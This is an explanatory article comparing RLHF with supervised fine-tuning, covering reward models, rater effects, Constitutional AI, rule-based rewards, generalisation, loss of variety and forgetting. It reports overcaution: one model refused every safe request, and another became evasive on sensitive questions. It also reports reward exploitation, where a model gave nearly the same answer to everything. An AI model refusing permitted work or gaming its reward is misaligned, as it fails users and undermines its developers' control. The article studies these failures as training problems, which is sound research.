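The same reward model can also score answers to many kinds of task. InstructGPT's reward model returned one number whether the prompt asked for a story, a rewrite or a list of ideas. Ouyang and colleagues could therefore run the PPO stage on 31,000 prompts for which nobody had written an answer. With SFT, each of those prompts would have needed a demonstration. When customers ask for something new, a developer using RLHF can add their prompts to training straight away, provided the reward model scores the new answers sensibly.

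Scores seem to help most where quality is a matter of degree. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) compared how well models trained to imitate good examples and models trained on preferences could identify the better answer. Preference training did much better on tasks with degrees of quality, such as judging summaries, but there was little difference on pass-or-fail tasks, such as judging whether a piece of code works. The tests measured how well models recognised good answers rather than how well they wrote them, but the researchers expected the results of reinforcement learning to improve roughly in line with recognition.

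### Raters decide what the score means

If researchers don't define the target behaviour, labellers may interpret it differently from them. Ziegler and colleagues also trained models to summarise Reddit posts and news articles, using 60,000 human choices for each. The researchers wanted summaries in the models' own words, but the models copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit and 98% for news. Labellers still preferred these summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time for Reddit and 84% for news. They slightly preferred an even simpler method, copying the first three sentences of the source, to the models' summaries.

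The labellers' instructions partly explain the copying. Labellers had to mark down invented information but had no instructions about copying, which is an easy way to be accurate. The researchers checked 30 summaries from each kind of model on each of two datasets, and found 26 and 29 of the copying models' summaries accurate, compared with 8 and 19 of the supervised models'. The researchers also suspected that some labellers looked for copied sentences to check accuracy quickly. Researchers and labellers chose the same best answer out of four less than half the time, while researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time.

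Starting reinforcement learning from a supervised model cut copying to 6% on Reddit posts and 30% on news, but labellers still preferred the models that copied more. Here the demonstrations kept the model closer to what the researchers intended than the comparisons did.

A programming error in the style experiments shows how much a model's behaviour depends on the reward. The error reversed the reward's sign, so training favoured whatever labellers liked least. This would normally have produced gibberish, but the error also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, and the text stayed fluent. Labellers had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model soon produced only that, whatever the prompt. The researchers were asleep during the run and found out only when it had finished.

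Several groups shaped InstructGPT's target behaviour. Ouyang and colleagues list their contractors, mostly English-speaking people in the United States and Southeast Asia; the researchers who wrote the instructions and settled difficult cases; and the customers who supplied the prompts. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) write in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* that in data work generally, annotators' judgements become the "human preferences" in the training data, but their managers or clients often choose which values come first.

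### What it takes to change a behaviour

Developers need to correct target behaviours after training has begun. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) reports that some annotators at OpenAI favoured replies about self-harm that gave a US suicide hotline number, which is no help to someone in another country. A developer may later want to remove this behaviour from a model.

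Suppose a model habitually gives a number that the developer wants to replace. If it learned the habit from supervised fine-tuning, the developer can search the demonstrations for the number, replace it and repeat the fine-tuning. If it learned the habit from RLHF, there may be no text to edit, because the preference for the number comes from the annotators' choices. The developer has to rewrite the rating instructions, explain them to the annotators, have them judge a fresh set of answers, and relabel or remove the old comparisons. Then the developer retrains the reward model, runs reinforcement learning again and tests the result.

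For a change like this one, where the developer knows the right wording, SFT is probably quicker, and it needs much less computation per run. RLHF is better for changing a quality that affects many kinds of answer. To make an assistant less preachy by SFT, someone has to find and rewrite every preachy demonstration. With RLHF, a few thousand comparisons might train a reward model to detect preachiness, even on prompts that no annotator has seen. Ziegler and colleagues made this plausible with 5,000 choices, but they trained for a single style, and none of these studies timed both methods on the same change. Researchers also disagree about how much this kind of control explains why companies adopted RLHF.

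A flaw in a set of comparisons can be hard to see. When Mu and colleagues first trained a model with human safety ratings, which made up only 1% of all the comparisons, it refused every safe request in their test. The annotators had been careful about unsafe requests, but only a third of the data for safe requests included a needless refusal as an example of a bad answer. The reward model's training data therefore contained three times as many good refusals as bad ones, and the model scored needless refusals almost the same as helpful replies. The researchers discovered the problem after the PPO run and repaired the data by adding a refusal as a bad answer to every safe prompt.

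Old comparisons can also preserve a goal that the developer has given up. Anthropic's early harmlessness comparisons often favoured the more evasive reply, but the company later decided that its assistant should engage with sensitive questions and explain any objection. For *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) gave new instructions to the crowdworkers who tested the models, but one model was trained on the old comparisons. Its harmlessness ratings fell late in training, probably because it was becoming more evasive and the crowdworkers now disliked that.

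### Goals written in words

*Constitutional AI* replaces human judgements of harm with written principles, partly so that a developer can change the goal without collecting new labels. Bai and colleagues wrote 16 principles. One is to choose the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The training has a supervised stage and a reinforcement learning stage, so the two methods can be compared under the same principles.

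In the supervised stage, a model already trained to be helpful answers a prompt meant to provoke a harmful answer, such as a request for help getting into a neighbour's wifi. The researchers have the model criticise its answer using a randomly chosen principle and then rewrite it, up to four times. They fine-tune a base model on the rewritten answers and ordinary helpful ones.

The second stage uses reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). The fine-tuned model writes two answers to each harmful prompt. Another model receives a principle and both answers, marked A and B, and the probabilities it gives to "A" and "B" become the training label, so an 80–20 split gives the reward model more information than a bare choice of A would. The researchers combined 182,831 of these machine comparisons with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, trained a reward model on them and ran reinforcement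 learning as usual.

Crowdworkers compared the models in conversation. The model from the supervised stage was less harmful than an RLHF model trained only for helpfulness, but more harmful than one trained on human judgements of both helpfulness and harmlessness, and less helpful than either. After the reinforcement learning stage, the model was significantly less harmful than all three, with little loss of helpfulness. Reinforcement learning therefore added a good deal to what SFT had achieved with the same principles, though it also used about 965,000 additional prompts, and the supervised stage relied on a model that had been through RLHF. The improvement over the model trained on both kinds of human judgement is less informative, because those judgements came from the period when raters rewarded evasion.

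To change the target, developers now edit a sentence, generate new labels and retrain the model. When some models became too harsh or accusatory, the researchers rewrote principles to discourage overreaction. They thought this improved behaviour but didn't measure the effect.

A principle such as "choose the less harmful response" leaves the labelling model to decide what counts as harmful. Mu and colleagues wanted more detailed control for OpenAI's models. They broke their policy into simple statements about an answer, such as "contains a short apology" or "criticises the user", and had a language model estimate the probability that each was true. They then added these to the usual reward:

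$$R_{\text{tot}}(x,y) = r_\phi(x,y) + \sum_i w_i f_i(x,y)$$

Here $r_\phi$ is a reward model trained only for helpfulness, $f_i$ is a feature such as the probability of one statement, and $w_i$ is its weight. The weights come from example answers that the written policy has already put in order. For each pair, with $y_a$ ranked above $y_b$, the loss is

$$\max\big(0,\; 1 + R_{\text{tot}}(x,y_b) - R_{\text{tot}}(x,y_a)\big)$$

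This reaches zero once the better answer leads by at least one point. Suppose that, for a dangerous request, the helpfulness model gives 0.5 to a brief polite refusal, 0.4 to a judgmental refusal and 2.0 to an answer with the dangerous content. Weights of −0.9 on judgmental language and −3.5 on dangerous content change the totals to 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5, which puts the answers in the intended order with the required one-point gaps. In the experiments, each type of response had around 20 features, and fitting the weights took a couple of minutes on a laptop, though the reinforcement learning run still had to follow.

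People labelled only 518 answers for this system, to check and improve the prompts for the grading model. The grading model has to be capable, though, as the largest one averaged 94% accuracy on those answers and the smallest 44%. The method suits behaviour that breaks down into simple checks, and the researchers expect it to be harder to apply to something like essay quality.

### Balancing helpfulness and harmlessness

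The weights, like $\lambda$ in Safe RLHF, make the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness explicit. Mu and colleagues had members of their team judge three large models without knowing which was which.

| Source of the safety reward | Answers free of unsafe content | Safe requests not refused |
|---|---|---|
| None, helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| Human ratings | 100% | 84.7% |
| Written rules | 97.3% | 97.0% |

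Which of the last two models is better depends on the application. The developer of a children's service might accept the extra refusals. The advantage of the rules is that a developer can see and adjust the weights. In a test on smaller models, researchers set the weights high by hand, which made a model about as safe as human ratings did, with many fewer needless refusals.

The choice of prompts also affects the balance. Training the models on a higher proportion of requests they should refuse made them safer but also more likely to refuse safe requests. Publishing the weights therefore discloses only part of how a developer set the balance.

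Written rules also helped update an old target. Mu and colleagues had a reward model trained on outdated safety data, and the language model trained with it never refused dangerous requests in the current house style. Adding the rules to the same reward model raised the rate of such refusals to 75%. It also made the language model safer and reduced needless refusals.

Companies now publish much longer statements of their goals. OpenAI's Model Spec, revised several times in 2025, ranks instructions by their source. OpenAI's own rules override those of a business building on the model, and the business's instructions generally override the user's. Anthropic's constitution of January 2026 explains its reasons at greater length and puts safety and ethics ahead of helpfulness. Such a document changes a model only once the developer turns it into demonstrations, comparisons or rewards. Anthropic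 describes using its constitution both to write training examples and to rank answers, so a written goal doesn't commit a developer to either method. Publishing the goal also lets outsiders check the model's behaviour against it, which they can't do with tens of thousands of private ratings.

### Steering with supervised training

Demonstrations specify behaviour more precisely than RLHF when the developer knows what the answer should be. A bank that needs the same disclaimer in every reply about mortgages can put the exact words in its training data. RLHF could reward the disclaimer only after the model had produced it.

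A comparison also doesn't record why the rater preferred one answer. In an example from Liu and colleagues, someone asks who the president of South Africa is. One answer is "Jacob Zuma". The other names Cyril Ramaphosa, says that political positions can change and recommends checking a recent source. The rater preferred the second, which was more up to date, longer and more cautious, but the label doesn't show which of these differences mattered. A reward model trained on many comparisons may learn which ones matter, but the developer can't tell from its single score what it has learned.

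Two supervised methods offer some of RLHF's flexibility. The first is context distillation, which Anthropic used to build the effect of a long prompt into its supervised baseline. Askell and colleagues' prompt ran to about 4,600 words and consisted of 14 imaginary conversations with a helpful assistant. The training objective is

$$\min_\theta\; D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_0(\cdot \mid C, x)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

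where $C$ is the prompt and $\pi_0$ is the original model. Ordinary SFT teaches one chosen token at each position. Here the model learns the full set of probabilities that the prompt produces, and this worked better than fine-tuning on the 14 conversations themselves. To change the target, a developer edits the prompt and repeats the training, with no raters involved.

None of the 14 conversations in the prompt showed the assistant refusing a dangerous request, yet the models often avoided harmful behaviour. But a prompt can only draw out behaviour the model has already learned to imitate. Askell and colleagues worried that an assistant might sound honest while falsely implying that it could book a flight. Anthropic dropped the method from its *Constitutional AI* experiments because it had seen little benefit compared with the gains from reinforcement learning.

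The second method is attribute-conditioned SFT, best known through SteerLM. As *HelpSteer* (2023) describes it, a model learns from human ratings to score answers on several qualities, then labels a large set of existing answers. The developer fine-tunes a language model to write each answer given the prompt and the scores. Poor answers can stay in the data because their labels mark them as poor. Once the model is in use, the developer sets the scores it should aim for, such as high helpfulness and low humour.

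In theory this comes surprisingly close to RLHF. If $a$ is the requested set of scores, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(y \mid x, a) \propto P(y \mid x)\,P(a \mid x, y)$$

This formula multiplies an answer's original probability by the chance that the answer earns the requested scores, whereas the ideal RLHF policy multiplies it by the exponential of the answer's reward. In the example of the student's email about a late assignment, the original shares were 70% good, 25% mediocre and 5% harmful. If these answers have an 80%, 20% and 1% chance of a top rating, asking for a top rating changes the shares to about 92%, 8% and 0.1%. RLHF with $\beta = 1$ gave 88%, 12% and 0.3%.

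*HelpSteer2* (2024) points out, however, that SteerLM's original training does not force answers to have the scores the developer requested. Its remedy, SteerLM 2.0, samples several answers from the trained model and uses them to pull the model towards the formula above, which reintroduces much of the RLHF procedure. In *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024), a version of SteerLM moved very far from its starting SFT model while DPO stayed close, but this version differed from the original SteerLM in several ways. Researchers still use the approach for comparison, as in *Steerable by Design* (2026).

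Adjustable scores are attractive because they let a law firm and a toy shop ask the same model for different levels of humour, whereas RLHF trains a policy towards one fixed reward. But if that reward favours following instructions, the toy shop can ask the RLHF model for jokes too.

### Following explicit constraints

The simplest form of control is an instruction with a definite limit. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT kept to such limits more often than GPT-3 did, but this gain again combines the effects of SFT and RLHF. A commenter on Goldberg's post read the paper's charts as showing that RLHF beat SFT here too, although the paper's text claims an improvement only over GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues also noticed that InstructGPT did worse when a prompt combined several constraints, such as a request for ten films made in the 1930s and set in France, or asked for a set number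 of sentences.

Mu and colleagues make a cleaner comparison, using a constraint set by the developer instead of the user. When the model refused certain requests, their policy required it to apologise briefly and say it couldn't help, without lecturing the user. They measured how often medium-sized models followed this style after SFT and again after PPO.

| Safety data used in training | After SFT | After PPO |
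|---|---|---|
| None, helpfulness only | 0% | 0% |
| Human ratings and ideal answers | 54% | 94% |
| The same, cut to 518 answers | 1% | 1% |
| Written rules and machine-written ideal answers | 56% | 77% |

After SFT on ideal answers, a little over half of the refusals had the desired style, and reinforcement learning then raised that share much higher. The automatic checks behind these figures resemble the rules used in training, so the bottom row may overstate the gain, but human ratings showed a larger one. More demonstrations might have narrowed the gap, since the human-written safety examples made up only about 3% of the SFT data. The row for 518 answers suggests that a handful of ratings achieves little. The rules needed the same number of human labels and reached 77%, because people had already written down what they wanted.

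## Behaviour on prompts unlike the training data

People ask deployed models for things no developer planned for, such as a eulogy in the form of a tax return. Developers can train on only a small sample of possible requests, so their control depends on generalisation, the extent to which the effects of training carry over to prompts unlike the training data.

### Continuing from one's own mistakes

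During SFT, the model predicts the next token of text that a demonstrator wrote. If it gives a wrong token high probability, the loss rises, but the next prediction still follows the demonstrator's correct token. In use, the model continues from its own output, including any mistakes. If it writes in a recipe that the rice should fry for an hour, it has to continue from a sentence that a competent demonstrator would not have written, which SFT has not trained it to do. Researchers call this mismatch between training and use exposure bias.

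Mistakes can add up quickly as an answer gets longer. Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance of making a mistake at each token, and that one mistake spoils everything after it. An answer of 50 tokens then contains 1.3 spoiled tokens on average, and an answer of 500 tokens contains 107, about 85 times as many. If the model recovered immediately from every mistake, the longer answer would average half a spoiled token. Real models fall between these two cases.

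In RLHF, the policy generates the text it trains on, so that text includes its own mistakes. An answer that corrects an earlier mistake should score higher than one that builds on it, so training rewards the policy for correcting itself. Stiennon and colleagues expected human feedback to matter particularly for long texts, where a model trained to imitate is most likely to drift from its training data.

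Exposure bias concerns unfamiliar text in the model's own answer, not unfamiliar prompts, and RLHF lets the model practise recovering from its mistakes only on the prompts in its training set. But a model probably makes more mistakes on an unfamiliar prompt, so this practice may help there too. If it does, RLHF's lead over SFT should widen as prompts become less like the training data.

### From Reddit to the news, and from English to French

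The first evidence came from summarisation. Stiennon and colleagues had their models, trained on Reddit posts, summarise CNN and Daily Mail articles without any further training. Labellers scored the summaries out of 7 and rated the RLHF models significantly higher than the SFT models trained on Reddit. The 6.7-billion-parameter RLHF model scored almost as well as a model of the same size fine-tuned on news summaries, although its summaries were only about half as long. At similar lengths, it nearly matched T5, a Google model that the researchers had also fine-tuned on news.

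The reward model also generalised well to news summaries. It agreed with labellers 66.5% of the time, almost as often as they agreed with each other (66.9%). A developer could therefore probably have continued reinforcement learning on news articles without collecting new comparisons.

Going from Reddit to the news is a modest step, since both tasks are summarising. InstructGPT seemed to generalise further. Ouyang and colleagues published a sample in which it follows a French request for a story about a time-travelling frog, although its fine-tuning data was almost entirely in English. They say it can "sometimes" follow instructions in other languages. They also show it describing code, which they call "far from perfect". They give no success rates for these examples and compare InstructGPT only with GPT-3. The French sample shows that fine-tuning in English can affect behaviour in French,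 but an SFT model might have done just as well.

### The same new inputs for both methods

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, compared the methods directly. For summarisation, they trained Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA base model on the Reddit posts and human comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues had collected, then tested it on new Reddit posts and on news articles. For instruction-following, they took SFT and RLHF versions of the same base model from AlpacaFarm, another group's release. They tested these models on three sets of instructions. The first came from the same process as the training prompts, and the second, AlpacaEval, drew on a mixture of other datasets. The third was the least like the training data and required several linked steps, such as sorting five emotions into two categories and explaining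 each choice.

GPT-4 compared each model's answer with a reference answer, and the researchers counted how often the model's answer won. They also tested best-of-n, which draws n answers from the SFT model (here 16) and keeps the one the reward model scores highest.

RLHF beat SFT on every test set, whether or not it resembled the training data. Whether RLHF also generalised better depends on the measure. On news articles, the two methods' win rates fell by about the same amount, so RLHF stayed ahead mainly because it had started ahead. The same was true on AlpacaEval, although in direct comparisons RLHF's win rate against SFT was about 3.5 points higher there than on familiar instructions. On the multi-step instructions, RLHF's performance fell much less than SFT's. This result is consistent with RLHF helping more as prompts become less like the training data, but it comes from only one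 dataset.

Best-of-n did better than RLHF at summarising but worse at following instructions. Its results on news suggest that a reward model can remain useful on unfamiliar inputs. The reward model's accuracy at predicting human choices fell only from 75.8% on Reddit to 71.6% on news. The researchers also trained OPT models, another family from Meta, in five sizes up to 6.7 billion parameters. They trained on short posts and tested on long ones, and made similar splits by sentiment and by forum. They scored the results with a separate reward model, and at the largest size SFT scored lowest on both familiar and unfamiliar posts.

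Kirk and colleagues used GPT-4 as the judge, so they checked its judgements against people's on 25 inputs from each summarisation test set. The table gives the share of summaries that each judge preferred to the reference summary.

| Summaries | GPT-4 | People |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit, SFT | 40% | 40% |
| Reddit, RLHF | 40% | 48% |
| News, SFT | 8% | 30% |
| News, RLHF | 24% | 30% |

On news articles, GPT-4 chose the RLHF summaries three times as often as the SFT ones, while people liked both equally. The comparison used 25 articles, so this disagreement could easily be chance, and the labellers in the earlier work did prefer RLHF on news. Still, the disagreement is a reason to treat GPT-4's ratings on unfamiliar inputs with some caution.

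Theory doesn't yet settle whether RLHF or SFT generalises better to prompts unlike the training data. In *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, Li, Yi and colleagues (2026) prove a bound on RLHF's generalisation error that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the amount of training data, so four times the data halves the bound. The proof assumes a linear reward model and training data that covers the relevant features. Bounds of this kind usually apply to new prompts from the same source as the training prompts, and this one does not compare RLHF with SFT.

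### Less variety

RLHF produced better answers than SFT, but the answers were also more alike. Kirk and colleagues drew 16 summaries for each of 500 posts from their summarisation models and measured variety in three ways. Summaries of the same post varied much less after RLHF than after SFT, both in their distinct word sequences and in their meaning, as measured with embeddings. The third measure used a classifier to check how often sentences from different summaries contradicted or implied one another, and it showed no real difference between the two methods.

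Summaries of different posts also became a little more similar. Best-of-n did not reduce variety on the first two measures, so the reward model alone can't explain the loss. The instruction-following models showed no clear difference in variety, possibly because the measures suit short texts.

The RLHF objective gives a reason to expect narrowing. If demonstrators tell ten jokes equally often, SFT trains the model to do the same. RLHF trains it towards a policy that weights each joke's share by $\exp(r/\beta)$, where $r$ is the joke's reward score, and Kirk and colleagues set $\beta$ at 0.05. Suppose one joke scores 0.1 more than the other nine. Under the Bradley–Terry model, raters would prefer it to any of the others only 52.5% of the time, yet its share would rise from 10% to 45%. If it scored 0.5 more, raters would prefer it 62% of the time, and the model would tell it more than 99.9%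 of the time. A single score also can't represent the different ways jokes can be good. If a dry joke and a silly one are each the best of their kind, the policy will still favour whichever scores higher.

Raters may add to the effect if they slightly prefer text that sounds familiar. Suppose that this taste adds $\alpha \log \pi^{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)$ to the reward, so that answers the SFT model finds likely get a bonus. The ideal policy becomes

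$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi^{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.05$, training cubes the original probabilities before it takes quality into account. If one of ten equally funny jokes starts at 20% and the other nine share the rest equally, training raises the common joke to 56%. Raters with this taste would choose it over another joke only about 52% of the time, a bias few people would notice in themselves.

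Kirk and colleagues tried values of $\beta$ from 0.01 to 1 and found that higher penalties gave less varied and generally worse summaries of each post, although the same formulas imply that raising $\beta$ should restore variety. PPO evidently didn't reach the ideal policy in these runs, so the formulas explain a tendency but can't predict how varied a particular model will be.

SFT can also change how varied a model's output is, so a chat model's repetitiveness is not all due to RLHF. *Attributing Model Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, a paper from the research group EleutherAI, starts from the well-known complaint that ChatGPT has only a handful of jokes. It distinguishes variety in next-token predictions from variety in whole answers, and finds that SFT and reward-based training affect the two differently.

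How much the loss of variety matters depends on the task. Variety helps a user who asks for twenty café names, but not one who asks for the boiling point of ethanol. Kirk and colleagues suggest that SFT may be the better choice for writing stories or for generating varied attacks to test another model.

Researchers have since tried to achieve both quality and variety. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) trains for both, as does *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026), which conditions reinforcement learning on different modes of answering. Because gibberish is also varied, *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025) looks at variety and quality together. The problem is not limited to training with human raters. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) studies the same loss of variety in models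 whose rewards come from a program that checks answers.

### When the rules change

The best-known experiments on generalisation also took their rewards from programs that check answers, so they are better evidence about reinforcement learning than about human feedback. A program can check answers to a new arithmetic problem as reliably as to an old one, but a reward model trained on human feedback may give the wrong score to a kind of answer that was not in its training data.

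*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) uses two tasks. In a card game, the model has to combine four cards to make 24. During training, jacks, queens and kings all count as 10, so a king, a queen and two 2s give 10 + 10 + 2 + 2. In the test, they count as 11, 12 and 13, and the same hand requires 13 + 12 − 2 ÷ 2. In the other task, the model follows directions through city streets. It gives its moves as compass directions during training and has to use "left" and "right" in the test. The researchers also changed what the model saw, from black suits to red ones and from streets in New York to streets in cities around the world.

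The experiments started with an 11-billion-parameter Llama model that had already had some SFT, then continued with either more SFT or reinforcement learning. Both methods used the same amount of computation for each rule change. The navigation scores in those tests count individual correct steps.

| Task | Change in the test | Starting model | More SFT | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
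| Cards, as text | Values of face cards | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards, as images | Values of face cards | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Cards, as images | Colour of suits | 23.6% | 13.7% | 41.2% |
| Navigation, as text | Words for directions | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, as images | Words for directions | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |
| Navigation, as images | Cities | 16.7% | 11.1% | 77.8% |

Every score rose with reinforcement learning and fell with SFT. However, the gains on new card values were small, and the model still solved only 15% of hands. Some of the gain depended on letting the model revise its answer after the program had checked it. With the same amount of computation, reinforcement learning on the text version added half a point when the model had one check and six points when it had ten.

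SFT's score fell from 80.8% to 1.3%, which looks more like a failure to use the new vocabulary than a loss of navigational skill, since random guessing would probably have scored higher. The model may have kept answering "north" when the prompt required "left".

Chu and colleagues still needed some SFT. When they applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model on the card game, every run failed, because the model rambled and the program could not find an answer to reward. Too much SFT was also a problem, because reinforcement learning could not correct a model that had already overfitted to the training rule.

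### Better demonstrations

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, tested whether the supervised models were ignoring the rules in their prompts. They used the card game and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid. In one test, they put a new rule in the prompt but scored answers by the old one. In most cases, the models did about as well as they had on the training task. Every training prompt had stated the same rule, so the models had learned to ignore it.

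The remedy was to vary the rule during training. For Sokoban, the researchers replaced "up", "down", "left" and "right" with four random words in each example and explained the words in the prompt. SFT models then handled new vocabulary much better, and their success on the trick version fell sharply, as it should for a model that follows the rules in the prompt. Varied prompts were not enough for harder puzzles, such as those with a larger grid or a fifth card, but demonstrations that included worked reasoning helped. Combining varied prompts with worked reasoning matched or beat reinforcement learning on these tasks.

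Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, make a similar case with mathematics. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems and tested it on twelve other kinds of reasoning task. Reinforcement learning raised its average score on those tasks from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT with one correct solution per problem led to a lower average on them, even when it matched reinforcement learning on mathematics.

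But reinforcement learning had used eight attempts at each problem, so the researchers gave SFT more data in stages. About 39,000 correct solutions, the number that reinforcement learning had produced, closed most of the gap. Adding 98,000 attempts with wrong final answers, to match reinforcement learning's total, closed the rest. These attempts may have helped because many of them contained good intermediate steps. The larger datasets also included more of the rarer solution methods, which the models used to solve more of the unfamiliar tasks.

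The source of the solutions also mattered. In the best dataset, 90% of the solutions came from the model that had already gone through reinforcement learning and 10% from Qwen3-14B, a stronger model. SFT on this mixture beat reinforcement learning. In the smaller experiment with one solution per problem, SFT on Qwen3-14B's solutions alone scored 1.1% on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options. That is far below chance, probably because the model failed to give its answers in a form the scoring program could read, so here too the score may understate how well the model reasoned.

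These results are good evidence against the claim that SFT can only memorise. They are weaker evidence that a developer can do without reinforcement learning, because Lin and colleagues also took their worked reasoning from a model trained with it. In both cases, the SFT models learned to copy good answers found through reinforcement learning. For models that handle images, *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) proposes improving SFT by filtering its data, which takes fewer resources than reinforcement learning.

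### Forgetting old skills

A model handles an unexpected request partly with abilities from its original training, so its response also depends on how much fine-tuning has damaged those abilities. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) used either SFT or reinforcement learning to train a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions or software tool use, and a robot-control model to pick up a can. The reinforcement learning rewarded success and had no KL penalty. They then tested the language models on unrelated benchmarks of general knowledge, common sense, truthfulness, coding and instruction-following, and the robot model on opening and closing drawers.

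Dozens of models were trained with different settings to compare the best trade-offs each method offered. As the new skill improved, scores on the old tasks hardly changed with reinforcement learning but fell with supervised fine-tuning, most sharply in mathematics.

The best predictor of forgetting was how far the model's answers on the new task had moved from its original ones, measured by KL divergence. This accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-recognition experiment, regardless of the training method, and 71% in the language models.

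The image experiment also shows why the methods differ. The network classifies a handwritten digit as even or odd by outputting a digit, and any even digit is correct for an even image. Suppose that, for one even image, it initially outputs "4" 30% of the time, "8" 19%, "0" 1% and odd digits the other 50%. Reinforcement learning can remove the odd answers while keeping the even ones in the same proportions, which doubles their shares to 60% for "4", 38% for "8" and 2% for "0".

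If the SFT data labels every even image "0", SFT has to move almost all of the network's probability on those images to an answer it rarely gave before. Both networks always answer correctly after training, but their divergence from the original network, measured as in the KL penalty, is 0.7 after reinforcement learning and 4.6 after SFT.

A model forgets less during SFT when the labels are close to the answers it already gives. Shenfeld and colleagues worked out the labels that would give perfect accuracy with the smallest possible divergence from the original model, and SFT on these labels preserved more of the model's earlier abilities than reinforcement learning did. SFT on answers from a model trained with reinforcement learning preserved about as much as reinforcement learning itself. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute reinforcement learning's small divergence to on-policy training,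 which reinforces answers the model already gives.

RLHF is also on-policy and usually adds a KL penalty, so it may well share this advantage. But a learned reward can favour answers that a correctness check would not, and can pull the model further from its starting point. Ouyang and colleagues added a pretraining term when training their main InstructGPT models, which suggests they did not expect the KL penalty alone to preserve earlier skills.

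## Which part of RLHF makes the difference

RLHF differs from SFT in four ways. It uses comparisons between answers, fits a reward model to them, trains the model on its own answers, and lowers the probability of answers that score badly. Researchers have built simpler methods that leave out one or more of these parts. If a simpler method keeps most of RLHF's gain over SFT, the parts it leaves out can't account for most of that gain.

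| Method | Comparisons | Separate reward model | Trains on the model's current answers | Explicitly pushes bad answers down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on demonstrations | No | No | No | No |
| SFT on the winners of comparisons | Yes | No | No | No |
| SFT on the model's own best-scored answers | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Best-of-n | Yes | Yes | No training | No training |
| DPO | Yes | No | No | Yes |
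| RLHF with PPO | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Supervised training on the best answers

The smallest change to SFT is to imitate the preferred answer in each comparison and discard the other. Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues (2023) did this in *SuperHF*, using 49,516 comparisons to train LLaMA-7B, an early Meta base model. GPT-4 compared answers from eight models and rated this one above both models trained with PPO. But when the Olmo 3 developers did more SFT on preferred answers, their model got worse. The starting points may explain the difference. LLaMA-7B had no fine-tuning, so it could learn from almost any decent answers, while Olmo 3 may already have written better answers than the ones it was imitating.

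A developer can avoid that problem by having the model supply the answers. In expert iteration, the model writes several answers to each prompt, a reward model picks the best, and SFT trains the model on that one. The improved model then writes the next batch. Developers often call a single round "rejection sampling", and OpenAI trained some deployed models on top-rated samples in a similar way.

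In the example of the student's email, the SFT model writes a good reply 70% of the time, a mediocre one 25% and a harmful one 5%. If it writes four replies and the reward model picks the best, the chosen reply is good 99.2% of the time and mediocre 0.8%. It is harmful only if all four replies are harmful, which happens about six times in a million. SFT on the chosen replies moves the model towards these percentages.

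The harmful reply becomes rarer even though no term in the loss penalises it. In the simplest reinforcement learning update, where the push on each answer is proportional to its reward, imitating one answer in four is the same as giving the chosen answer a reward of 1 and the others 0. Subtracting the average reward of 0.25 changes these to 0.75 and −0.25, so the update explicitly pushes the rejected answers down. When the answers come from the current model, this can make training less noisy but doesn't change the average update, because the pushes from an equal reward for every answer cancel out on average. With a fixed set of answers from elsewhere, the pushes don't cancel, and pushing down can matter a great deal.

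In theory, training on a model's own answers also achieves little if nobody judges them. A method called SPIN treats each human demonstration as the winner of a comparison and the model's own answer as the loser. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that a simplified version of SPIN makes the same updates as SFT, on average. The paper also cites experiments in which SPIN and similar methods beat plain SFT, so the proof must leave out something that matters in practice.

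Mukobi and colleagues suspected that the reward model was the crucial part of RLHF and that PPO might be unnecessary. Their method, SuperHF, has the model write 16 answers to a prompt and makes one supervised update on the highest-scoring answer, $y^*$, before sampling again. The loss is

$$L(\theta) = -\log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x) + \beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting model. The second term matters. Without it, the model reached the highest rewards by giving nearly the same answer to everything.

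Starting from an instruction-tuned LLaMA, SuperHF scored higher than PPO on a second reward model that neither method had trained against. GPT-4 also rated SuperHF highest of the eight models, although its preferences were circular. It preferred SuperHF to Alpaca, Alpaca to the model trained on winning answers, and that model to SuperHF.

This is good evidence that a supervised loss can make use of a reward model, but weaker evidence that such a loss is better than PPO, because the PPO baseline performed poorly. The researchers spent months and hundreds of runs tuning it. In a sweep over settings, 37% of the PPO runs diverged and only 15% raised the reward, compared with 85% of SuperHF runs. A company with an experienced reinforcement learning team might have got much better results from PPO. For a small team, however, a method that works on the first attempt is clearly appealing, even though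 SuperHF took about six times as long per training run.

### A reward model with no further training

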